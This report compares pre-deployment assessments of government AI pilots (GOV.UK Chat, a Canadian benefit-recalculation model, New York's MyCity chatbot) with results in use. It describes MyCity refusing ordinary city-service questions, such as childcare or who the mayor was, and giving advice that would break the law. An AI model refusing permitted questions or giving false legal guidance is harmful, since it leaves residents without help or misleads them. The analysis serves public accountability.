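# What government AI pilots revealed that pre-deployment assessments missed

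## Government AI pilots and the assessments made before them

Public bodies use AI systems to answer questions from citizens, to help officials write, and to decide which benefit claims a person should look at first. Officials normally make a written assessment of such a system before it goes into use. A pre-deployment assessment is any dated document or test, completed before a system goes into use at a given scale, that sets out what the system will do, risk or deliver. Many governments also run pilots, in which they use a system on real work or with real users, for a limited time or with a limited number of users, to help them decide on wider use. Where a government publishes both an assessment and an account of what happened later, readers can compare the two if they know what the system does, how it reaches the public by stages, and what the assessors were trying to find out.

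### Three kinds of system

Public chatbots are the most visible kind of government AI pilot. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of a passage. On its own, the model may answer from old or foreign material, and it can produce a hallucination, which is false content presented as fact. Government chatbots therefore tend to use retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits official pages into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot of the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), works this way. Its transparency record in the UK's public register of algorithmic tools,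 GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, puts the chatbot's store at about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. A language model also screens each answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it. Errors can still occur if the search fetches the wrong passage or the model misstates the right one. The United States launched a federal chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

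Drafting and summarising tools use the same sort of language model, but the user is a member of staff. An official gives the tool a case file, a set of consultation responses or a recording of a meeting, and it produces a summary, minutes or a draft letter. The official is supposed to check the output against the source and correct it. The net saving is the time the tool saves minus the time spent checking, so a hurried official who skips the check can make the tool appear to save more. Omissions are a particular worry because a missing sentence is usually harder to notice than a false one.

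Models that score or sort benefit claims do not have to process language. Developers train them on past cases with known outcomes, and the model then gives each new case a score or a category. A common technique, the random forest, builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their votes. Based on the result, some cases go to an officer for checking and others pass straight through. The referral rate is the share of applications that the model sends to an officer. The model can err by referring a good claim or by letting through a case that needed checking. The second error is hard to detect because nobody looks at the case again unless the claimant complains or an auditor samples it.

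### From internal test to full service

A system normally starts with internal tests, in which only staff use it. *How the beta phase works*, UK government guidance for teams that build digital services, calls the next two stages private beta and public beta. In private beta, a team invites a limited number of people to use the service, and in public beta, it opens the service to anyone who needs it. A team may also choose a soft launch, opening the service without advertising it. The last stage is full service.

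GOV.UK Chat shows how the number of users grows between early testing and launch. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes five phases of testing: three inside government, one with a dozen users, and one for which the team invited 1,000 people. In November 2024, the team put a link to the chatbot on selected business pages and let people in from a waiting list (Government Digital Service, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). That pilot reached 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions, and a second pilot, inside the GOV.UK mobile app, gave 641 people access for four weeks (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The soft launch followed on 26 March 2026, and the team used it to watch how people behaved in real conditions before the announcement in May (Government Digital Service,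 *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). By then the app had 563,000 registered users, all of whom could opt in (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

The names of the stages don't reliably describe what happened in them. GDS announced the 2024 test as a private beta and later counted it as one of two "public pilots". The team also changed models between stages, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the app pilot. Comparing an assessment with a later result therefore requires knowing how many people took part, who they were and which version they used.

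### What the assessors try to find out

Officials choose from half a dozen main instruments, and each has its own central question.

| Assessment | Central question | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | What could happen to people because of the way the system processes their personal data? | Whether the system gives useful and correct answers |
| Equality impact assessment | How may the system affect groups that equality law protects? | How often the system is wrong overall |
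| Algorithmic impact assessment | How serious are the likely effects of automation, and which safeguards does that call for? | How the system performs on live cases |
| Security test and red-teaming | Can someone break in, or provoke the system into harmful output? | How well the system serves an ordinary user |
| Offline accuracy test | How often is the output right on a prepared set of cases? | Whether real cases look like the prepared ones |
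| Business case | Will the benefits exceed the cost? | Who bears the cost of errors |

The law requires some of these assessments. European and UK law requires a DPIA wherever processing personal data poses a high risk to people. The DPIA for GOV.UK Chat led GDS to remove pages containing personal data from the chatbot's store. The software also rejects any question in which it detects an email address, phone number or card number. In an equality impact assessment, a UK public body records effects on protected groups, such as disabled people. A business case usually rests on an estimate of benefits, such as staff hours saved or phone calls avoided, which officials convert into money and compare with the system's price.

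GDS asked staff from across government to red-team the chatbot, or attack it on purpose, before the first outside users arrived. It later worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on jailbreaking, which means tricking a chatbot into producing output outside its intended use. The testers judged the chatbot resilient but would not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tests its chatbot offline, without live users, by pairing questions with ideal answers and having a second language model grade the chatbot's replies. The measures include factual precision, roughly the share of statements in a reply that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that the reply contains. Human experts also score samples. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) lists six criteria: whether answers stick to the retrieved pages, whether they are relevant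 and given when they should be, factual accuracy, completeness, consistency, and the risk of embarrassing the government.

That list is thorough, but it covers only the chatbot and not the people using it. After the 2023 experiment, GDS found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Accuracy tests and attacks on the software cannot detect this, because it concerns users' attitudes. The 2025 transparency record has a different gap. Under impact assessments, GDS listed a DPIA, a review under the government's Secure by Design framework and an IT Health Check, all completed in September 2025, for a test with at most 2,000 users. It listed no equality impact assessment. The team may have made one elsewhere, but the entry does not show whether anyone examined how the chatbot serves, for example, people with a learning disability.

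### Canada's assessment of an Employment Insurance model

Canada's federal algorithmic impact assessment comes closest to a single form for everything. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish it before a system goes into production, and to update it afterwards. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) counted 22 published assessments by August 2024. One concerns Employment Insurance, the benefit for people who lose their jobs.

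Officers must recalculate a benefit when new information, such as a corrected employment record, arrives after they have processed the claim. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports about 300,000 recalculations in a normal year and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest on its own claims data to predict whether recalculating a terminated or dormant claim would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. It can then close the "no change" cases and give its officers the rest. The department released the assessment on 16 April 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

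The form works by points. Answers about risk add up to a raw impact score, and answers about safeguards to a mitigation score. In the spring of 2024, under the rules in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a project could collect at most 126 raw points from 51 questions and 46 mitigation points from 34. A department with at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its raw score. With fewer, it takes off nothing. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, fixes the impact level:

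- Level 1 (little to no impact): 0% to 25%
- Level 2 (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level 3 (high): 51% to 75%
- Level 4 (very high): 76% to 100%

The Employment Insurance model received 30 raw points and 29 mitigation points. The dates suggest that the 2024 maxima applied to this version of the form. If so, the mitigation score was 63% (29 out of 46), too low for the deduction, and the raw score was 23.8% (30 out of 126), which puts the model at Level 1. With 33 raw points, it would have been at Level 2.

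Most of the 30 points have little to do with claimants. Eighteen come from questions about data, including four for using several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. Five other questions cover effects on rights, on equality and privacy, on health, on economic interests, and on the environment. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five and received one point for each. A claimant's possible loss of money therefore counted for a quarter as much as the use of several data sources.

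Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covered a one-off version of the model and used an older edition of the form.

| | One-off version (form 0.9.1) | Continuing version (form 0.10.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 27 | 30 |
| Impact level | 2 | 1 |
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes (+3) | No (0) |
| Role of the system | Replaces a human decision (+3) | Supports an officer (+2) |
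| Connects to other IT systems? | No (0) | Yes (+4) |
| Peer review | Required | None |
| Plain-language notice to the public | Required | None |
| Estimated loss in the worst case | $300 median, $900 average | No figure |

The later assessment gave the model a higher score but a lower level. The older form had fewer questions, so its maximum score was presumably lower, and Kaye reports that the Treasury Board team has adjusted the scoring as it added questions. But the department also changed its answer to the question about public scrutiny. If that question was still worth three points, the earlier "yes" would have brought the later score to 33 and the model to Level 2. The model, which had gone from a single run to continuing use, would then have needed a peer review. The department gave no reason for the new answer, and the form has no space for one.

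Departments fill in the form themselves, and their answers can be inconsistent or incomplete, as the Employment Insurance assessment shows. The department answered that the system interfaces with other IT systems, but also that it holds its information in a closed system with no connection to any other. It stated that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but also that the system cannot produce reasons for its recommendations. When asked why the impact on rights and on equality would be small, it pasted in the same paragraph about reducing the backlog that it had used to describe the project's benefits. It had not done a gender-based analysis of the data, the Canadian check for unequal effects between groups, and had consulted nobody outside the federal government. The form's instructions also bias the risk score downward, because a department that does not know an answer must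 choose the option with the lowest score.

Some answers, such as "very effective" for how well the system will meet clients' needs, are too vague for any later finding to contradict. Four others are specific enough to check.

The most important figure is the 90% that Employment and Social Development Canada gave for the model's success in identifying "no change" claims. The department's earlier assessment gave the same figure alongside a probability of change of "around 10%". If that 10% applies to all the recalculations in the backlog, closing every file unread as "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time, and the model would be no better. If it applies only to the files that the model marks as "no change", then one closed file in ten has the wrong benefit rate. The department's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023) reports that the one-off model completed more than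 40,000 claims in July 2023. If the department closed all of them as "no change", the second reading implies about 4,000 errors, some in the claimant's favour and some against. Because the average estimated loss is three times the median, a minority of claimants would lose far more than $300.

The department also promised random manual spot checks of claims with no expected change. These would show how accurate the model is if the department published how many files its agents checked and how many were wrong. Its 2023 notice called the model a success based on the number of claims completed, and gave no error rate. Publishing one is clearly feasible, since *Chapter 4* of the Government of Canada's 2024–25 annual report on Employment Insurance gives an accuracy rate of 99.6% for a different model, which processes employers' comments on employment records.

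The third claim, that the backlog would shrink, has broadly come true. The number of claims pending review halved between March 2023 and March 2024 and reached its target the following year. The model's contribution is hard to determine because, over roughly the same period, the department tripled the number of officers trained for complex reviews, from 681 to 2,038.

Finally, the department rated the effects of the decision as reversible and listed as one of its safeguards that an officer will carry out the recalculation if a client asks about the file. Counting these inquiries and the corrections that follow would test this. But at Level 1 the department does not have to give notice that a model is involved, and claimants who have never heard of the recalculation have little reason to ask about it.

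## What counts as a failure the assessment missed

Suppose an auditor found that Canada's Employment Insurance model had closed thousands of files with the wrong benefit rate. The department could reply that its stated 90% success rate had allowed for such errors. A critic could point to the department's answer that the model would have "little to no impact" on people's economic interests. Both would be quoting accurately, but they would disagree about whether the assessors had missed the failure.

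A miss is a failure seen in use that the earlier assessment either did not specifically identify or greatly underestimated. "Seen in use" means that something went wrong for real users or in real cases, or that a promised benefit fell well short. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. The narrower definition suits a comparison of predictions with results, because harm that has not happened is still a prediction. A practical test for "greatly underestimated" is whether the true size of the problem would have changed the risk rating, the safeguards or the decision to launch.

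### Six cases close to a miss

Six situations are borderline under this definition. The table illustrates them with an invented model that selects benefit claims for an officer to check.

| Case | Invented example | Is it a miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated risk | Assessors expect the model to refer 2% of good claims, and auditors later find 20% | Yes, if the gap passes the threshold |
| Failed safeguard | Assessors name the risk of wrong referrals but call it small because officers will correct them, and the officers rarely do | Yes, with a separate label |
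| Ignored warning | Testers report the 20% before launch, and managers launch anyway | No |
| Outside the remit | The only assessment is a DPIA, which concerns personal data and not wrong referrals | No, but officials left a gap |
| Never assessed | Nobody wrote anything down before launch | No, because there is no prediction to compare |
| Undetectable with the data collected | Nobody rechecks the claims that the model lets through | Unknown |

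A failed safeguard gets its own label because the assessors found the hazard and were wrong only about the remedy. The lesson is to test safeguards before relying on them, whereas the lesson from a hazard that nobody named is to search more widely. An ignored warning doesn't count as a miss, because the assessors were right and their managers decided not to act on it.

The remit is harder to handle fairly, because officials often set it themselves. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compared impact assessments across several fields and argued that their "impacts" are stand-ins for harm. Environmental assessors, for instance, estimate how much a project will pollute a river but do not measure the illnesses that follow. A stand-in can suit the organisation and still be far from what people suffer. The paper also points out that agencies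 carry out their own privacy impact assessments and declare them adequate. An agency in that position could excuse almost any failure by drawing the remit narrowly. It is therefore fairer to read all the assessments of a system together and record a gap where none of them covered the matter.

If nobody collected the data needed to detect a failure, the absence of a reported failure is not evidence of success. This applies to the files that the Employment Insurance model closes, as long as the department publishes no spot checks. If complaints later reveal such a failure, it counts as an ordinary miss, though not necessarily a careless one. For example, a team whose test data do not record claimants' ethnicity cannot measure whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, but it can still write down that it does not know.

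### What makes two documents comparable

A matched pair consists of a dated assessment and a later published finding about the same system, close enough in subject for a comparison. It has to meet three conditions:

- The assessment has a date, and that date is earlier than the failure.
- The later finding comes from a named source, such as an audit, a court or an official evaluation, so that readers can check how the source reached it.
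- The prediction is specific enough to be wrong.

Whether an assessment appears to have missed a failure can depend on which dates are compared. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had described to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They compared each incident with the filing in force when the harm began or, if the starting date was unknown, when a database recorded the incident. Where they knew both dates, the record typically came 117 days after the start. When they used the recording date for every incident, another 106 appeared to have been disclosed in advance, because this counted filings made after the harm began. Similarly, if a government department updates its online assessment after a failure and no copy of the old version survives, the assessment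 can appear to have anticipated the failure.

Environmental planners have long experience with the third condition. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tried to check 865 predictions from the environmental statements of 28 UK projects against what had happened. They could check only 488 (56%), mainly because data were lacking, the wording was vague, or the timing prevented it. Of the predictions they could check, 79% were accurate or nearly so, which is 44% of all 865.

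Wood and his co-authors also found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. The number may be low because the assessors were thorough, since the audit covered about 31 predictions per project. But the shortage of data that prevented so many checks could also have hidden unpredicted impacts.

### An assessment that predicts everything

Suppose a team lists forty risks for a new chatbot, including inaccurate outputs, overreliance by users, biased data and misuse by attackers. When the chatbot later gives people the wrong visa fee, the team points to the entry on inaccurate outputs. If the chatbot had leaked an email address or given useless answers to people with poor English, another entry would have fitted just as well. The list is broad enough to cover almost any failure, but nobody could have used it to prevent the visa error, because it gave no reason to check fees before anything else.

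An entry in an assessment counts as a prediction only if someone could describe, before launch, a result that would prove it wrong, so an assessment with forty entries might contain only three predictions. The entry "the chatbot may quote last year's visa fee in the weeks after a change" passes because a tester can check it and could find it false. A general worry can also become specific if the team adds a number, for example that at most 5% of answers will contain a false statement.

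Real risk documents can be emptier than this imaginary one. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. They found 64,116 cards with a section on risk, but 96% of these sections were exact duplicates. Most developers had left the template's request for details in place. The cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risk, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 distinct risks. Even with this many risks listed, developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in recorded incidents.

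In the study of company filings, whether an incident counts as missed depends heavily on how strictly risks and incidents are matched. Allmendinger and his co-authors sorted both into 24 types and counted an incident as missed if the company disclosed no matching risk either before the incident or in its next filing. They then repeated the comparison with looser matching rules.

| What counted as a match | Share of all incidents missed | Share of social system harms missed |
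|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 98% |
| The same one of seven broad domains | 42% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 33% |

Social system harms include disinformation and the concentration of power. Every row uses the same filings and incidents, so a looser rule alone cut the overall share of misses by almost half. Another 5% of incidents matched a risk that companies disclosed only afterwards. These would also be misses under the definition used here, which brings the strictest figure to 55%.

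Even matching by 24 types counts vague warnings as disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models independently reread the passages behind 94 successful matches. One model found a specific description of the harm in 46 cases, only a general sentence in 43, and no real match in five. One of the general sentences was Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as advance disclosure of false statements by its Bing chatbot. If the sample is typical, companies had specifically described a little over a fifth of the incidents in advance, rather than the 45% that matching by type suggests. Companies write these filings for investors, so these percentages do not apply to government assessments, but anyone who compares government assessments with results must also decide how loosely to match.

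### Two measures

Two fractions describe how well an assessment predicted what happened. Suppose assessors name ten specific risks and six failures then occur in use, four of which the assessors had named.

- **Share of failures foreseen:** 4 of 6, or 67%. The other two failures are misses.
- **Share of warnings that came true:** 4 of 10, or 40%. The other six warnings are false alarms, meaning risks that the assessors named specifically and that did not appear in use.

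Weather forecasters use the same arithmetic. Training slides from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR, 2018) call the share of events that forecasters predicted the "hit rate", and the share of forecasts that did not come true the "false alarm ratio", which is 60% in this example. Forecasters can also count the days when they predicted no storm and none came. Assessors cannot count the failures that no one named and that never happened, so it makes no sense to call an assessment "90% accurate" overall.

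Both fractions are necessary because assessors can improve one while making the other worse. If they add ten more risks to the list and one of these comes true, they have foreseen five of the six failures (83%), but only five of their twenty warnings (25%) came true. The list of forty generic risks would score 100% for failures foreseen. Its share of warnings that came true could be almost anything, since a single wrong answer is enough to confirm a warning like "outputs may be inaccurate". Vague entries must be removed before counting because neither fraction can correct for them.

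A low share of warnings that came true is not necessarily a bad result. If GOV.UK Chat never reveals personal data, the warning in its DPIA counts as a false alarm, even if the Government Digital Service prevented a leak by acting on it. The fractions also weigh all failures equally, so a misplaced comma in a letter counts as much as a family's lost benefit. And with only six failures, moving one from "foreseen" to "missed" changes the result by 17 percentage points, so the sorter's judgement matters.

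### How knowing the outcome distorts the comparison

Whoever judges whether an assessment missed a failure usually knows what went wrong. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it really was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports the classic experiments. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told how it ended. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence giving the ending, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the text.

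In one run, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Estimates also rose when the ending was false, from 21% to 38% for a Gurkha victory among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

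Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, someone who reads an old sixty-page assessment knowing that the chatbot quoted the wrong visa fee will notice the one line about outdated pages, and may take it for a clear warning. Hindsight can therefore make an honest miss look as if someone negligently ignored a warning.

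Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias using a city's decision about whether to pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who could prevent a flood costing $1 million. Hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the 25 students who heard the evidence as a planning question, 24% wanted to hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a lawsuit after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. About half of this second group also heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but these instructions made practically no difference. The study was small, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may invite blame in a way that a planning meeting does not.

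Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. The replication database FORRT, in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures. In one failure, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the "ignore the outcome" experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies dealt with depressive symptoms and their summaries share an almost identical sentence. The size of the bias is uncertain and may depend on the material.

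One easy precaution is for the person comparing the documents to write down the assessment's specific predictions before reading what happened. With a famous scandal, that person already knows the outcome, but the assessment's exact wording still limits what they can find in it. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier researchers reduced hindsight bias somewhat by having participants write down reasons for other outcomes, but no method eliminated it.

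### Which cases come to light

The choice of cases can bias the results before anyone starts sorting failures. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, cite a register of at least 55 automated systems that the UK government has used, and argue that the public has had too little opportunity to examine such systems before or after launch. We can't compare a system's failures with its assessment unless the assessment is published. Departments that publish voluntarily may be the more careful ones, which would make assessments in general look better than they are. But when a court or an inquiry forces publication, the system has usually already run into problems, which would make assessments look worse.

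Scandals are also much easier to find than systems that work quietly. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards quote the researcher Joanna Redden's observation that people often learn of an automated system only after it has gone wrong or become controversial. Incident databases have the same weakness because they depend on media coverage. In the study of company filings, the companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

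Suppose a hundred systems go into use after equally careful assessments, and five fail badly in ways nobody foresaw. Someone who collects cases from the news will find only those five, so every assessment they look at will have missed a failure. In the other 95, assessors may have identified dozens of risks that officials then prevented, but prevented failures rarely make the news. There may also be failures among the 95 that nobody has noticed. Cases collected this way can show what kinds of failure assessors overlook, but not how often. To measure that, officials would have to commit in advance to publishing a system's results, whatever they turn out to be.

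## Answer accuracy in public chatbots

When officials publish one figure about a chatbot, it is usually accuracy. New York City put its business chatbot's accuracy above 95%, and the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) puts GOV.UK Chat's at 90%. Neither figure is enough to work out how likely a shopkeeper or a benefit claimant is to get a correct answer, because that also depends on how often the chatbot answers, how much it leaves out, and whether its answer changes with the wording of the question.

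### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. Completeness means an answer contains everything the person needs, such as the income limit for a benefit. Consistency means the same question gets the same answer each time, even if someone words it differently. The answer rate is the share of in-scope questions that the chatbot answers at all.

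Developers can raise accuracy by lowering the answer rate. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot a question that it is meant to handle, and it answers all of them, 80 correctly. The developers then set it to decline when its confidence is low, and it declines 20 questions, including eight that it would have answered correctly. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% (72 out of 80), but the number of people who get a correct answer falls from 80 to 72. The change may still be worthwhile, since only eight people now get a wrong answer instead of 20, and a wrong answer about a visa can do far more harm than having to phone for help. But anyone who sees only the accuracy figure will think that the chatbot is helping more people.

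Inconsistency is even easier to overlook. One chatbot might always fail on the same 10% of questions, while another fails at random on one attempt in ten. Both score 90% if testers ask each question once. If testers ask each question three times, the first chatbot gets 90% of the questions right all three times, and the second only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) launched its chatbot in September 2023 as part of MyCity, a website that Mayor Eric Adams had promised would be a "one-stop shop" for city services. It was meant to make it easy for business owners to check the city's rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, and its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000 (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

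Reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's MyCity chatbot in early 2024. They found that it confidently gave answers to basic business questions that would have led businesses to break the law. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also approved of shops refusing cash, which the city had banned in 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

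Adams replied that the city would fix the problems and end up with "the best chatbot system on the globe." Officials added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, and improved some of the answers. The Markup observed that they also appeared to restrict the kinds of question the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025, OTI extended the chatbot beyond business rules to the general city information that New Yorkers get from the 311 helpline.

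By the summer of 2025, the most visible problem was refusals. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, draws on OTI's own weekly reports. In one of them, OTI staff analysed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23. Five of the 23 were about childcare, including how to apply for it. The chatbot also failed to answer who the current mayor was. It answered questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance with "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics," although all three are city government topics. The audit does not explain how OTI chose the 48 questions, so they may not be typical, and they do not show that the chatbot failed to answer half of all proper questions.

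The auditors then tested the chatbot themselves. They asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line, and the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question in the same words, they got a detailed answer. The question "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" got nothing useful, but changing the end to "5 year old kid" produced a full reply. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors noted that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. OTI answered that generative AI does not always produce the same output and that the underlying content kept changing. Both are true, but a parent could still miss useful information because of the word order they chose. OTI's report for August 2025 had recorded no inconsistent responses.

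OTI and the auditors also disagreed about how to measure negative feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Fifty of the 70 ratings (71%) were negative. OTI instead cited negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. That figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure could overstate dissatisfaction if annoyed users were more likely to leave a rating. Because most answers went unrated, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of users who were dissatisfied.

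The dispute over accuracy was similar. OTI reported a rate above 95% every week, with almost no hallucinations. The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that OTI had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" rather than the number of questions asked. When divided by questions asked, the weekly rates for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. If OTI's rate was at least 95% in the week with the 84.8% rate, its denominator left out at least one in ten of that week's questions. OTI's rate also did not include answers that its staff had marked as having "Room for Improvement." A chatbot that wrongly refuses to answer can still have almost no hallucinations, because a refusal contains no false statement about the city's rules.

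Very little is known about what OTI predicted before launch. When the auditors recommended structured attempts to find flaws in the chatbot, OTI replied that it already made them and provided a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. The summary lacked the detail the auditors needed to judge whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers, and the audit does not say whether the test came before or after the September launch. The illegal advice of 2024 therefore cannot strictly be called a miss, because there is no dated prediction to compare it with. But by the expansion of March 2025, the chatbot's wrong answers had been public knowledge for a year, so nobody at OTI could have been surprised that its answers on new subjects were also unreliable.

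Early in 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save around half a million dollars. By 4 February, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended." The test had lasted more than two years, and OTI had told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

### GOV.UK Chat from 2023 to 2026

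The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published much more about its chatbot, so readers can follow what the team knew at each stage. The 2023 experiment had gone well with a dozen users, but weaknesses became clearer once GDS had invited 1,000 people. In January 2024, GDS reported that answers fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK requires. The chatbot also hallucinated a few times, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some questions got no answer because the software then handled whole pages at once and the relevant page was too long. Even so, nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful.

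Ambiguous questions caused problems again in the web pilot, which began in November 2024. The chatbot could not answer some of them with confidence, and some people got no answer at all. GDS does not connect the two findings, but a likely explanation is that a more cautious system had turned some potential hallucinations into refusals. Refusals are safer for users and would improve an accuracy figure that counts only answers, but they still leave people who phrase their questions badly without help.

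GDS then let the chatbot ask users what they meant. For the next pilot, inside the GOV.UK app, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. The table compares what GDS had documented before each stage with what it found afterwards.

| Stage | Known or written beforehand | Found in use |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, 2023 | Attacks by colleagues, expert scoring, a DPIA, good results with a dozen users | Accuracy below GOV.UK's standard, a few hallucinations, some users too trusting |
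| Web pilot, from November 2024 | The findings of the 2023 experiment | Unclear phrasing left some questions unanswered |
| App pilot, 2025 | Transparency record with two risks: jailbreaking and inaccurate responses | 88% of in-scope questions answered, after an average wait of 10.7 seconds |

The transparency record in the last row, the Government Digital Service's (GDS) *GOV.UK Chat*, may have been published after the four-week app test began. It appeared on 7 October 2025 and describes the test in the present tense, but GDS has not said which day the test started. The assessments listed in the record date from September.

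Neither of the two risks in the record is much use as a prediction. The entry on inaccurate responses starts with the statement that any AI tool may produce them, which is too vague to test. GDS then offered the reassurance that the current version was "beating industry standards," without naming the standards or giving a score. The team was already measuring accuracy, so it could easily have included an expected error rate. GDS did not list unanswered questions as a risk in the record, although it had seen them in both earlier stages and had by then built the clarifying questions to deal with them. Because GDS published no forecast, there is no way to tell whether it expected 12% of in-scope questions to go unanswered.

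Jailbreaking, the other risk, is easier to judge. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts in the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. Strictly speaking, the warning about jailbreaking was a false alarm, though this result does not rule out a rare success.

### How many people get an accurate answer

The pilots' most quoted result is a rise in accuracy from 76%, GDS's earliest benchmark, to 90%. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many answers fail because they address only part of the question. GDS's accuracy figure therefore depends a good deal on completeness, and an answer rated inaccurate may contain no false statement.

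GDS does not spell out what the 90% is a percentage of. It can hardly be the share of all in-scope questions that got an accurate answer, because only 88% got any answer. The natural reading is that it applies to the answers given. In that case, and if both figures describe the same kind of questions, 100 in-scope questions lead to the following results:

- 12 get no answer.
- 9 get an answer that fails the standard, often because something is missing.
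- 79 get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%).

By this calculation, about one person in five with a proper question does not get an accurate answer, twice as many as the headline figure implies. The calculation depends on details that GDS has not published, such as whether a clarifying question counts as an answer. There is also no answer rate for the earlier 76% figure. If the old version answered nearly everything, the share of people who get an accurate answer has barely changed, and the main improvement is that fewer get a bad one. If the old version often declined to answer, the improvement is much larger.

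Some of the nine failed answers are deliberately incomplete. When GOV.UK does not contain a full answer, the chatbot gives what the Government Digital Service calls a "partial" answer and points to the closest guidance. This seems sensible if the chatbot makes clear that something is missing. An answer about a benefit that omits the income limit without warning is more dangerous because it looks complete.

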